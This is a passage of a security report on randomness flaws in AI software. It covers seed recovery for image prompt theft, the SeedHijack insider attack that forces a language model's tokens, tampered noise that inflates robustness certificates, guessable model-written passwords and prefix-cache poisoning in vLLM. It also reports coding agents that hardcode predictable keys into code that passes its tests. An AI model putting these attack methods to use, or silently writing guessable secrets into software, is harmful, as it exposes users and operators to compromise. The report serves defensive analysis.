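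The researchers found that an estimate of the starting noise needed an MSE below about 0.1 before changes to the modifiers mattered more than the error in the noise. Their best method of estimating the noise from the picture only got down to 1.00, whereas the exact seed reproduces the noise with no error.

PromptPirate uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with 150 random sets of modifiers, generates a picture from each with the recovered seed and compares it with the target. The best sets are more likely to survive and combine with one another, and random changes add variety. After 25 rounds, or up to 3,750 pictures, the algorithm returns the best set. This takes about an hour on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

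Mächtle and colleagues compared PromptPirate with three methods that don't recover the seed. Prompt Stealer uses a classifier trained to recognise modifiers. CLIP Interrogator describes the picture and adds the phrases that match it best. P2HP adjusts the model's numerical representation of the prompt and converts it back into words. The researchers tested each method on 100 images and compared pictures made from the original and recovered prompts with new, shared seeds. The scores below are LPIPS similarities, so higher is better:

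| Method | Subject given | Subject unknown |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPirate | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Prompt Stealer | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| P2HP | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.40 | 0.37 |

PromptPirate scores only 0.05 higher than the best rival when the subject is given and 0.03 higher when it is not, which are relative gains of 11% and 8%. Prompt Stealer is better at recovering the meaning of the original text, scoring 0.77 against PromptPirate's 0.71 when the subject is given. Mächtle and colleagues argue that this matters less, because different prompts can produce nearly identical pictures and a thief mainly wants to reproduce the look.

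The seed explains only part of the gain. When the researchers ran PromptPirate on 50 prompts with a wrong seed, its scores fell by an average of 5%. If that is a relative drop, a score of 0.52 would fall to about 0.49, which is still better than Prompt Stealer's. Mächtle and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the seed's importance when they call the correct one essential. They also tested each method on pictures from the version of Stable Diffusion it was built for, so some of the difference may come from the image models.

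Better seeds would not end prompt theft, because three of the four methods don't use the seed. Newer attacks have also made progress without access to the image model's internals. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) found that adding noise to a picture, scrambling it slightly or stamping visible text across it did little to stop its attack. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* (2026) reports that its attack beat existing methods by a wide margin, and that altering images to mislead attackers gave only limited protection once the attackers adapted.

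### When the attack works

The attacker must know which model made the picture, have a copy of its encoder, and know exactly how the software turns a seed into noise. This is realistic for open models. Mächtle and colleagues found only seven different models among CivitAI's 50 most-liked uploads in August 2025, so an attacker who wasn't sure which one was used could try them all. PromptPirate also needs the full model and its settings. The attack as the researchers tested it doesn't apply to a company that keeps its encoder and noise generator private.

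Exhaustive search works only if the initial noise comes from a small set. In practice, this means that either the seeds come from a narrow range or the noise comes from PyTorch's CPU generator, which uses only 32 bits of the seed. Generating the noise on a graphics card avoids the 32-bit limit, but an attacker can run that generator too, so a seed such as 42 is still easy to find.

According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Why Do ComfyUI and A1111 Generate Different Images with the Same Seed?*, the image program ComfyUI generates its noise on the CPU so that a seed works more consistently on different hardware. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the company's Diffusers library, recommends always using a CPU generator when reproducibility matters. In June 2026 the guide still didn't mention the 32-bit limit, so users who followed its advice may have unknowingly made their seeds easier to recover.

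The picture must also be fairly close to the original output. Ordinary JPEG compression didn't stop SeedSnitch, but heavy editing might. Cropping or resizing would probably defeat a simple comparison unless the attacker could undo the change, because the entries of the picture would no longer line up with those of the noise.

The attack is a risk only to artists who remove the seed and prompt before they share a picture. The people whose pictures Mächtle and colleagues studied were not at risk, because they had already published both.

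### Affected software and the developers' responses

Mächtle and colleagues refer to five affected projects, but their table lists six. They notified the developers 45 days before publishing and had received few replies by the time the paper appeared.

| Software | Weakness | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOMATIC1111 | 32-bit limit, on macOS only | None reported |
| ComfyUI | 32-bit limit | None reported |
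| Diffusers | 32-bit limit, in certain configurations | Hugging Face acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change |
| Easy Diffusion | Narrow seed range | In discussion with the researchers |
| InvokeAI | 32-bit limit | None reported |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 reference code | Narrow seed range and 32-bit limit | None reported |

There is little sign of a fix since then. A copy of PyTorch's generator code from January 2026 still discards the upper bits of the seed. The researchers also sought CVEs, the public identifiers for flaws in specific products. In mid-2026, *CWE-339*, an unofficial index at cve.yack.one, listed two CVEs for small seed spaces, neither for an image generator. The index may be incomplete, and developers may have recorded the flaw under another category.

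In May 2026, the project page of Mächtle and colleagues offered the code for SeedSnitch but still listed PromptPirate as "Coming Soon", so other researchers could easily check only part of the work.

### Better seeds

PyTorch's developers had already released an extension for secure random numbers, but it doesn't solve this problem. One mode collects fresh randomness from the operating system and doesn't let users set a seed, which they need to regenerate a picture while they refine the prompt. The other encrypts the output of the Mersenne Twister but starts from a 32-bit seed, so an attacker can still try every seed.

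Mächtle and colleagues recommend replacing the random number generator with ChaCha20, a well-studied cipher that can also produce random numbers, and using 256-bit seeds. Generating the noise would take about eight times as long, but this step accounts for less than 0.04% of the time needed to make a picture, so the total slowdown would be under 0.3%. Compatibility is a bigger drawback, because the same seed would give different noise under the new generator. Programs would have to keep the old generator for anyone who wanted to reproduce earlier work.

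The new seeds would also have to be random. A 256-bit seed field offers no protection if the user enters a guessable number such as 42, so software should generate the seed and save it for the user.

A company that generates images on its own servers could also mix a salt, a long, secret random value, into every seed. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), which uses the starting noise as a watermark, protects its process with such a salt. Customers could keep using short seeds, but outsiders could not generate the candidate noises. This would be less useful for programs whose users exchange seeds to reproduce one another's pictures.

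The 32-bit limit could also undermine the use of seeds to prove authorship. In *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) propose using a public hash function to calculate the seed from the author's identity, the prompt, the settings and some random bits. None of these inputs has to be secret. An impostor would need to find random bits that, combined with their own identity, give noise that produces a matching picture. Lee and colleagues report that the chance of success can be as low as 2^−50 per attempt.

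If someone built this system on PyTorch's CPU generator, however, an impostor who knew the prompt and settings would need to match only the lower 32 bits of the original seed. Each attempt would succeed with probability 2^−32, so about 3 billion attempts would give an even chance of a false claim. Each attempt takes one hash calculation, and an ordinary computer can do billions of them within hours. *NoisePrints* also adds a hash function when it generates the noise, to make a valid seed harder to recover. That protection also depends on a large seed space, because an attacker can hash all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds.

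## Predicting or replacing the generator behind token sampling

A language model's text depends on random numbers. An outsider who sees only the text can try to work out which numbers the server used or will use next, while an insider who has tampered with the server's software can choose them. Predicting the numbers from text alone is much harder than the known weaknesses of common random number generators suggest. Tampering works almost every time, but it requires access that usually allows simpler attacks.

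### What a token reveals about the generator

The Mersenne Twister keeps an internal state of 624 numbers, each 32 bits long. It scrambles the bits of each number before outputting it, then calculates the next 624 numbers from the old ones with a fixed formula. The scrambling is reversible, so anyone who sees a full output can recover the original number. After 624 consecutive outputs, they have the whole state and can calculate every later output. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these outputs supply 19,968 bits, slightly more than the 19,937 needed to determine the state.

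Someone reading generated text never sees those outputs. In the earlier example, where "water", "wine" and "milk" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the token "wine" shows only that the random number lay between 0.5 and 0.8. A token with probability p reveals −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for "water", 1.7 for "wine" and 2.3 for "milk", or about 1.5 on average. At that rate, an attacker would need at least 13,400 tokens to get as much information as the state contains. Many tokens in real text reveal far less because the model gave them probabilities close to 1. A token with a probability of 0.99 reveals about 0.01 bits.

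In principle, an attacker could still recover the generator's state from fragments of its outputs. The Mersenne Twister is linear, so each output bit is an exclusive-or of certain state bits. If the sampler picks "water" whenever its random number is below 0.5, each "water" shows that the number's first binary digit is 0. This gives the attacker one exact equation, and enough equations determine the state. Gumbel-max sampling makes this much harder, because the chosen token shows only that its random number came out ahead in a comparison with perhaps 50,000 others.

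Searching for a short seed would take far less text than reconstructing the state. The probability that a wrong seed reproduces a given passage is the product of the tokens' probabilities. For 30 tokens like those in the example, that is typically about 2^−45, so if there were 2^32 possible seeds, usually only the right one would fit. The finished text fixes the probabilities at every step, so the attacker could calculate these once and check each seed's random numbers against them, without rerunning the model for each seed.

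These figures describe an idealised attack, and You and colleagues did not recover a seed or a state from text. In their experiments, the attacker's code read the state directly from the running program. An outsider who wanted to predict someone else's text would need all of the following:

- The model's probabilities. Calculating them requires the model's weights, the sampling settings and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the operator.
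- Reproducible arithmetic. Rounding differs between types of hardware and can depend on which requests the server processes together. Small errors matter little when checking a seed, because most random numbers fall well inside an interval. In a prediction, however, one wrong token changes the probabilities of everything after it.
- An isolated random stream. If many users share a generator, the outsider must know how many numbers the other requests have consumed.
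- A guessable seed, either from a small range or left at a published default.

### The generators in PyTorch and vLLM

You et al. state that the Mersenne Twister is the default generator in PyTorch, vLLM and two other widely used packages. This is true of PyTorch on CPUs, but large language models mostly run on GPUs. On Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch's built-in random operations use a different algorithm, Philox4x32-10, according to the *Generator* page of its official documentation.

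Philox scrambles a counter together with the seed to produce four 32-bit numbers for each value of the counter. It has no evolving state to reconstruct, so the Mersenne Twister's 624-output rule doesn't apply. But it isn't cryptographically secure. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, note that Philox's designers deliberately weakened the underlying cipher to make it faster. Anyone who knows the seed can jump straight to any point in the sequence.

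PyTorch's graphics-card code once used a variant of the Mersenne Twister, but a user-forum thread, *Pytorch Random Number Generation Algorithm*, records that the developers removed it. You et al. ran their tests on an Nvidia card, where PyTorch would normally use Philox. Their claim that the Mersenne Twister is a universal default is therefore wrong for the most common way of serving language models.

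A PyTorch program can set its own seed or have PyTorch generate one. PyTorch generates seeds from the system's source of randomness or, less safely, from the current time.

vLLM's defaults are easier to guess. Its older engine, V0, left the seed unset, so vLLM produced different text on each run. The newer engine, V1, uses a seed of 0 unless the operator picks another number. vLLM's documentation explains that operators cannot leave it unset, because several worker processes may have to sample the same tokens. They do so, for example, in speculative decoding, where a fast method drafts tokens and the main model checks them. Any server on the default settings therefore uses a seed that everyone knows.

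Knowing the seed is still not enough to predict another user's text. Requests without their own seed share one generator, so the random numbers a user gets depend on the server's traffic since it started. vLLM also doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default, because the way it schedules requests can change the output. Its batch invariance option removes this effect, but results still repeat only on the same hardware and vLLM version. An outsider would have the best chance just after a server with little traffic restarts, when the generator is at the beginning of a known sequence.

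If a user supplies a seed with a request, vLLM gives that request its own random number generator. Other people's traffic no longer affects its random numbers, so anyone who knows the seed, prompt, model and settings can try to reproduce the answer. Users usually want this reproducibility, but it becomes a problem if an application sends the same seed with every customer's request, because customers who ask the same question will tend to get the same answer.

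One user's seed can change another user's text. On Nvidia cards, vLLM often samples with FlashInfer, a fast library that doesn't support separate seeds for each request. When any request in a batch has its own seed, vLLM switches the whole batch to its own sampling code. The two methods can pick different tokens. This doesn't bias anyone's answer, but an outsider trying to predict the tokens must also know which method vLLM used.

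When vLLM runs on a CPU, it draws a 31-bit seed for each token from PyTorch's generator, a Mersenne Twister. It then uses another algorithm, SplitMix64, to expand that seed into noise for the whole vocabulary. The text therefore reflects the Mersenne Twister's output only indirectly.

On one AMD chip design, vLLM saves time by using the same noise for every request in a batch if no request sets its own seed and no filter removes unlikely tokens. Two users who send the same prompt at the same moment could receive the same answer, however good the generator is.

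These details may soon change. vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document* describes a rewritten core that uses Gumbel-max sampling, and vLLM's developers say in *Model Runner V2* that they plan to make it the default.

### Choosing the random number

SeedHijack, demonstrated by You and colleagues, is an insider attack. They assume that someone has slipped malicious code into a library that the serving software relies on, such as PyTorch's random-number module. Attackers have compromised widely used software in this way before, including SolarWinds' network-management software and the compression tool XZ Utils. The malicious code needs access to the running program and to the final token probabilities at each step, but not to the model's weights or training data. It then supplies a number from the interval of the token the attacker wants, just as 0.85 selects "milk" in the earlier example.

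You and colleagues first tested the attack on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. They ran 540 trials, covering 20 prompts, nine combinations of sampling settings and three seeds. A trial counted as a success only if every token matched the attacker's chosen text. The attack succeeded in 538 trials, or 99.6%. In the other two, the target token had a probability below about one in 10 million, so its interval was too narrow for the computer's arithmetic to represent reliably.

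The researchers then tested SeedHijack on two versions of Qwen2 and two of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded in all 180 trials on each model. Training these models to follow instructions or reason step by step did not prevent the attack, because such training changes only the token probabilities, and SeedHijack acts after the model has calculated them.

The near-perfect scores follow from the design, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software's arithmetic is precise enough. Larger models would probably give similar results.

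The claim by You and colleagues that an attacker can force any token at any position is too strong, however. Several of their tests used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens (for example, those that together make up 90% of the probability) and discards the rest. A discarded token has no interval, so no random number can select it. Safety training can therefore still hinder the attacker by making the opening words of a harmful reply so unlikely that the sampler discards them.

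Their claim that the attack is undetectable also needs qualifying. Inspecting the model would reveal nothing wrong, but You and colleagues also claim that the attack evades perplexity monitoring, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. They report no experiment to support this. If an attacker forced ten tokens that each had a probability of one in 1,000, an honest sampler would produce that sequence about once in 10^30 attempts. A monitor that recorded the probabilities of the chosen tokens could easily detect the attack.

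An operator who records seeds can also check for tampering by replaying a suspicious request on a clean machine and comparing the answers. This requires reproducible arithmetic, which an outsider would also need to predict the output.

### Is the generator worth attacking?

An insider who can do all this hardly needs to tamper with the random numbers. An ordinary random-number function doesn't receive the token probabilities, so SeedHijack's code has to get them from the sampling step. Code with that access could usually replace the chosen token directly, which would also leave the weights and the model's probabilities unchanged.

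Tampering is harder to notice in the generator, because many programs share the same random-number library and a reviewer looking for manipulated answers might not think to check it. A tampered generator can also damage systems other than the sampler. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He et al., 2026) reports that it can undermine text watermarks.

You et al. propose a quantum random number generator as a defence. It is a card that measures tiny fluctuations in light, and nobody can predict these measurements, however much computing power they have. In a separate test of 100 trials, SeedHijack succeeded every time with the ordinary generator and never with the quantum one. The median time per token rose by 0.6%, from 12.58 to 12.65 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile rose by 59%.

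SeedHijack replaces the sampler's random numbers, so it doesn't need to predict them. The defence worked because the sampler took its numbers from a source that the attacker's code didn't control, not because the numbers were unpredictable. An attacker who could change the code that reads the quantum random numbers could still substitute their own.

For their test setup, You et al. generated 50 million numbers in advance and stored them in a 400-megabyte file. Anyone who could read the file would know the supposedly unpredictable numbers, and anyone who could write to it could replace them. They argue that continuous statistical testing would help confirm the numbers' integrity, but such testing can't detect whether someone has copied the file.

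The supply of random numbers could also be a problem. The tested sampler uses one number per token, so the file would last for 50 million tokens, but a Gumbel-max sampler with a vocabulary of 50,000 would exhaust it after 1,000. The card produces 600 million bits a second. If each number takes 64 bits, that is enough for the Gumbel-max sampler to generate about 190 tokens a second, and a busy server generates thousands.

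A cryptographically secure generator with a long, random seed is enough against an outsider attack and needs no special hardware. You et al. accept that such generators resist prediction, but object that an insider could replace their output. The same objection applies to a hardware source unless the operator can trust every step between the device and the sampler. Signed packages and checks on the running software address the insider threat more directly, whichever generator the operator uses.

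### Biased noise and false safety certificates

Tampering with a generator makes more sense when the attacker doesn't need to choose a particular output. Dahiya and colleagues showed this with randomised smoothing, a method of measuring how reliable an image classifier's answer is. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. It then calculates a certified radius, which is the amount of change that the answer should withstand:

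R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice, the software uses a cautious estimate of p_A and sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, a p_A of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58.

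The guarantee holds only if the noise follows a normal distribution. If the noise is too weak or too lopsided, it may not produce the changes that would alter the label. The classifier then appears more consistent than it is, and the radius comes out too large.

Dahiya and colleagues altered the default generator of NumPy, a numerical library, to distort the noise in several ways. They certified 500 small CIFAR-10 photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, and compared the results with those from the unaltered generator. The comparison covers only images that received the same label with both generators. The last column of the table shows the results of NIST's frequency test, which checks whether a stream contains about as many ones as zeros. A sound generator should pass at least 980 times out of 1,000.

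| Distortion of the noise | Images with a radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest increase | Frequency tests passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong skew to one side | 28% | 81 times | 0 |
| Mild skew to one side | 9% | 18 times | 299 |
| Strong concentration near zero | 26% | 41 times | 0 |
| Mild concentration near zero | 7% | 6 times | 309 |

The 81-fold increase overstates the danger. At these settings, even perfect agreement among all 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 0.80, so the image's radius must have started below 0.01, which is almost no guarantee. Smaller increases on more images measure the danger better. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier work on another image collection, in which the chance of finding a change that fooled the classifier was 17% at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

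The strong skew would also be easy to notice. Of the 374 images that the classifier labelled correctly with honest noise, it labelled only 287 correctly with the strong skew. With the mild skew, it labelled 363 of them correctly, so a user who watched only the accuracy would probably miss the skew.

NIST's suite contains 15 tests of whether a stream of bits looks random. When Dahiya and colleagues ran it on distorted streams of a million bits, three of the tests caught every distortion: the frequency test, the cumulative sums test and the runs test. For the two mild distortions, however, their pass rates fell clearly only above 100,000 bits. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for these three tests. The suite can therefore detect the attack, but the recommended minimum may not be enough data.

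Testing the finished noise instead of the raw bits catches different problems. Dahiya and colleagues applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether numbers follow a normal distribution, to 5,000 values from each generator. The test clearly rejected all the skewed versions, but the version with a mild concentration near zero passed, with a p-value of 0.045 against a threshold of 0.01. Repeating the test 1,000 times exposed this version, even with only 100 values per test, so a single pass is weak evidence that a generator is sound.

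Their results also show the unmodified Mersenne Twister failing most of NIST's tests in all 1,000 runs. They probably made a mistake in preparing its output, because it failed even the frequency test every time, and a generator that produced such unequal numbers of zeros and ones would be useless for simulations.

Statistical tests cannot detect every malicious generator, however much data they get. Dahiya and colleagues cite Dual EC DRBG, a generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted for an official standard in the early 2000s. The security company RSA made it the default in one of its encryption libraries, although researchers had already raised concerns about its design. In 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards. A generator with this kind of backdoor can produce numbers that look random to everyone except the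 holder of its secret, who can predict them without accessing the server again.

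## Passwords and identifiers made up by a language model

When someone asks a chatbot for a random password, the model writes it token by token, like any other text. Even a perfect random number generator doesn't make the password hard to guess, because the sampler picks each password with the probability the model gives it. If the model gives one password a probability of 36%, a sampler that works correctly returns it in about 36% of requests, whether its random numbers come from the Mersenne Twister or a quantum device. An attacker can therefore ignore the generator and learn which passwords the model produces most often.

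### Why models have favourites

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of cases. Five other model families also produced certain numbers unusually often, including 73 and 47.

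Raising the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, makes sampling more varied, but not by enough. Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities. In some of these tests, the top option's logit was more than 14 above the next one's, giving it odds of over a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one, and a 70/30 split would need a temperature of nearly 17.

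Much of this unevenness comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, it put 66% of its probability on a single digit. Before assistant training, the same model gave no digit more than 14%. Jang and colleagues found that the error in the OLMo-2 models grew at each of three stages of assistant training. In another model, further training on non-instruction text did not increase the error.

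Newer models don't necessarily choose more randomly. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each equally often. If the models had done so, an attacker would have succeeded 75% of the time against any server. Always attacking the least-inspected server succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against the later Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

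Asking for a long string doesn't remove the bias either. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for random 16-character strings and collected 1,000 from each. They allowed 95 characters, but Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 68. MiniMax-M2.5 used all 95, but unevenly, and all six models failed a test for uniformity.

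One proposal is to have the model write two strings and compare them character by character, so that a preference for certain characters largely cancels out. This evens out the average result, but it can't add unpredictability, because if the model writes the same pair of strings again, the comparison gives the same answer.

### Irregular's password test

The best-known test of model-written passwords is *Vibe Password Generation*, which the security company Irregular published in February 2026. The researchers sent the prompt "Please generate a password." 50 times to each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, always in a new conversation. The coding agent that wrote their test scripts set the temperature to 0.7 without their noticing. They reached Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, without the hidden instructions that Anthropic's own apps add, so users of those apps may get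 different passwords.

Claude's 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. Password meters score the characters in a password without accounting for how often a model produces it, so a password like this can look strong. KeePass, a popular password manager, rated a Claude password of this kind at around 100 bits.

None of the 50 passwords used the same character twice. By the birthday calculation, about 84% of truly random 16-character passwords drawn from 70 characters would contain a repeat. Language models seem to avoid repeats when generating random-looking strings, which makes the strings easier to guess.

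The other two models rarely repeated a whole password, but their patterns were just as visible. In the published lists, 44 of GPT-5.2's 50 passwords begin with "v", and 41 of Gemini's begin with "K" or "k". (Irregular's text puts the Gemini figure at "almost half", which is too low.)

When Claude generated ten passwords at a temperature of 0, all ten were the one it generates most often, and two of ten still were at 1.0, its maximum temperature.

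Press reports give different numbers for Claude. According to NDTV's *Using An AI-Generated Password?*, only 23 of 50 passwords were unique, and one came up 10 times. The local news site This is The Coast, which carried the original Sky News story, prints several of these passwords, and none is on Irregular's Opus 4.6 list. They must come from a separate test, also by Irregular. The reports don't name the version tested, but the passwords resemble a prefix that Irregular associates with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so it was probably an older model.

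GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked secrets, later collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of those from Opus 4.6 were distinct, the lowest share of any model. This is consistent with Irregular's 60%, because the share of distinct passwords falls as the sample grows.

| Test | Model | Passwords | Distinct | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, published list | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 30 | 18 times |
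| Irregular, reported by Sky News | Claude, version not given | 50 | 23 | 10 times |
| GitGuardian | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | About 70 | Not given |
| Irregular, published list | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 49 | Twice |
| Irregular, published list | Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 50 | Once |

The number of distinct passwords a model produces is a poor guide to how safe they are. The unnamed Claude model produced fewer distinct passwords than Opus 4.6, but an attacker with one guess would succeed 20% of the time against it and 36% of the time against Opus 4.6.

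### Why 27 bits is too generous

Irregular estimated that an Opus 4.6 password has about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 bits for a random string of the same length. The researchers summed the Shannon entropy of the characters at each position. An entropy of 27 bits suggests about 134 million guesses, which seems weak but not useless.

Adding up the uncertainty at each position treats the characters as independent, which they are not. In Irregular's list, all 26 passwords that begin with "G" continue with the same seven characters. Those seven add no uncertainty once the first letter is known to be "G", but the calculation counts each position separately.

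A password with probability 0.36 limits the min-entropy to −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits, far below 27 bits. Two independent requests both return that password with probability 0.36², or 13%.

Trying more guesses also helps an attacker. In the sample, 26 of the 50 passwords appeared only once. Under the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, that share, 52%, is the estimated chance that the next password will be new. An attacker who tried all 30 known strings would therefore succeed about 48% of the time. As a rough check, four of Irregular's ten passwords at temperature 1.0 were already on the list of 50.

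By the same figures, if a program used five such strings as unique identifiers, there would be a better than even chance that two of them matched. With truly random 98-bit strings, it would take more than 600 trillion strings before the odds of a match passed even.

With a sample of 50, the true probability of the most common output could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, which puts the limit on min-entropy between 1 and 2.1 bits. No value in that range is safe for a password. A different prompt could also change which output is most common.

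Irregular estimated the entropy of one GPT-5.2 password from the model's own probabilities, which OpenAI's service reveals for the five most likely tokens at each step. The first character had about 2.2 bits of entropy, while the fifteenth had a 99.7% chance of being "2". The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random string of that length. This estimate accounts for how each character depends on the earlier ones, but it covers only one password, and others could have higher or lower totals. It is also an estimate of Shannon entropy, so the most likely GPT-5.2 password could be easier to guess than 20 bits suggests.

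### Secrets that coding agents write into software

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, may invent passwords when they set up a database or a login system. Unlike a person who asks a model for a password, the user may not know that the model wrote it, because they may never look at the code.

Coding agents can run a command that produces a secure password, but Irregular found that they don't always do so. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually wrote the password itself. With Opus 4.6 it usually called a secure generator when asked to "generate a password", but usually wrote the password itself when asked to "suggest a password". Some agents used a secure method when asked to set up "a secure MariaDB server", but could write the password themselves when the request left out the word "secure". Irregular gives examples rather than counts, so its tests don't show how often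 this happens.

For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), the security company Invicti had several models write 20,656 web applications and found that each model reused its own set of secrets. The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 applications, or 5.7%. Invicti blames training data full of example code with hardcoded passwords. These strings don't look random, so a careful reviewer should notice them.

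In one restaurant-ordering application, GPT-5 set the key for signing login tokens to "supersecretjwt". A login token records who the user is and what they may do, and the server trusts any token with a valid signature. Invicti's researcher found the key in the application's files, used it to sign a token that described an ordinary customer as an administrator, and gained access to the management pages. An attacker with a list of secrets that models often generate could easily guess this key, because it was the one GPT-5 used most often.

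Functional tests don't catch this kind of mistake, because a login system works just as well with a predictable key. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which agents' code passed its tests but was insecure. In 10 of these insecure cases (5.9%), the agent had written a key, token or password directly into the code, often alongside otherwise correct login logic.

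GitGuardian trained simple statistical models on its 8,000 samples to find out how common model-written passwords are in real projects. It applied them to 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub, the code-sharing site, between November 2025 and March 2026. The statistical models classified about 28,000 of these passwords as model-written. At least one of the 28,000 appeared in each of about 1,800 configuration files of a type that usually holds live credentials. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread.

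The 28,000 flagged passwords are only 0.08% of the total, so false positives could account for all of them if the classifier wrongly flagged one human-written or random password in 1,200. GitGuardian set strict thresholds but gives no false positive rate for the GitHub data. Strict thresholds also miss some model-written passwords, and public code is weak evidence about private systems.

SecurityBrief reported that 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% across GitHub. The 3.2% includes strong passwords and keys that people pasted in, so it doesn't measure how often the model invented the secret.

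### Calling a generator instead

A model can avoid its own bias by running a program that draws the random values, but only if the program gets a fresh, unpredictable seed. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to choose a random digit. The models called Python's standard random function without setting a seed, but the results were the same on every run, probably because the test environment reset the generator to a fixed seed each time.

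Telling the models to seed the random number generator from the clock mostly removed the bias. However, requests made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results, and Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Asking a model to make up the seed itself brought the bias back, because the model chose some seeds more often than others.

A seed taken from the clock is too easy to guess to be used for generating passwords. Irregular recommends tools that use a cryptographically secure generator, such as `openssl rand`. It also advises developers to add technical controls that block or replace passwords the agent makes up, rather than rely only on written instructions to the agent.

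The safest approach is to keep the password away from the model. GitGuardian points out that a password in a chat has already passed through the provider's servers and may remain in a log on the user's computer. The same is true if an agent runs a secure generator and reads the result. A setup script can avoid this by generating the password when it runs and sending it straight to a password store.

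### What an attacker needs

This attack works only if the language model wrote the secret itself and the attacker can sample the same model or a similar one. A model's favourite passwords change between versions, so a list from Opus 4.6 may help little against a password from Opus 4.5. But some patterns are shared more widely. GitGuardian found the sequence "#kL9" in passwords from models by four different companies. Its statistical classifiers also identified the language model that wrote a password in 55% of cases and the company in 65%, so one leaked password may reveal which model to sample to guess the others.

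The attacker must also be able to test guesses. A login page that locks an account after five attempts stops a search through millions of passwords, but offers little protection if the first guess has a 36% chance of being right. Someone who has stolen a database of hashed passwords can test guesses without limit. A slow hash function makes each guess take longer, which would help against a 27-bit search but hardly at all against a list of 30 strings. A token signed with a guessable key is even easier to attack, because any user can check guesses against their own token without contacting the server again.

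## Predictable identifiers in serving and agent software

The software around a language model creates identifiers that users rarely see. A server uses some of them to find stored computations to reuse, and others to send each reply to the right user. If two identifiers match by mistake, or an outsider can predict one, a user may get an answer based on someone else's text.

### How prefix caching works

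A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. For each token, it calculates a set of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions or a long document, so a server can save time by storing these numbers and reusing them. Engineers call this prefix caching.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the program's documentation, explains how vLLM finds the stored numbers. It cuts the prompt into blocks of, say, 16 tokens and calculates a hash for each full block. The inputs to the hash are the previous block's hash, the tokens in the block and any extra information, such as the hash of an image. Because each hash includes the one before it, the last hash in the chain stands for the entire text up to that point. When a new prompt arrives, vLLM looks up its blocks in order,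 reuses the stored numbers as far as they match and calculates the rest. With blocks of four tokens, a 14-token prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier prompt can reuse the numbers for eight of them.

Including the previous block's hash matters because the numbers stored for a phrase depend on all the text before it. Some servers save more time by reusing a passage's stored numbers wherever the passage appears, and *HijackKV* (2026) describes an attack on them. The attacker submits a passage that other users are likely to send, with malicious text in front of it. The server stores the numbers for the harmless passage, which the malicious text has influenced, and reuses them for the next user who sends that passage. The attack needs no hash collision, but chaining the hashes prevents it because the same passage gets a different hash when different text precedes it.

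A collision breaks that protection. Suppose one user's prompt contains a contract, another's contains a recipe, and a block from each has the same hash. The server then answers the second user with numbers calculated from the first user's text. The error can spread to later blocks if the next tokens in both prompts are the same, because each block's hash includes the one before it. Neither user gets an error message, but the second may get a strange answer.

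### CVE-2025-25183 in vLLM

In early 2025, vLLM calculated these hashes with Python's built-in `hash()` function, which gives a 64-bit result on modern computers. Programmers mainly use it to organise data in memory, where speed matters more than security. Python mixes a random secret into the hashes of text strings but not of whole numbers, and software represents tokens as whole numbers.

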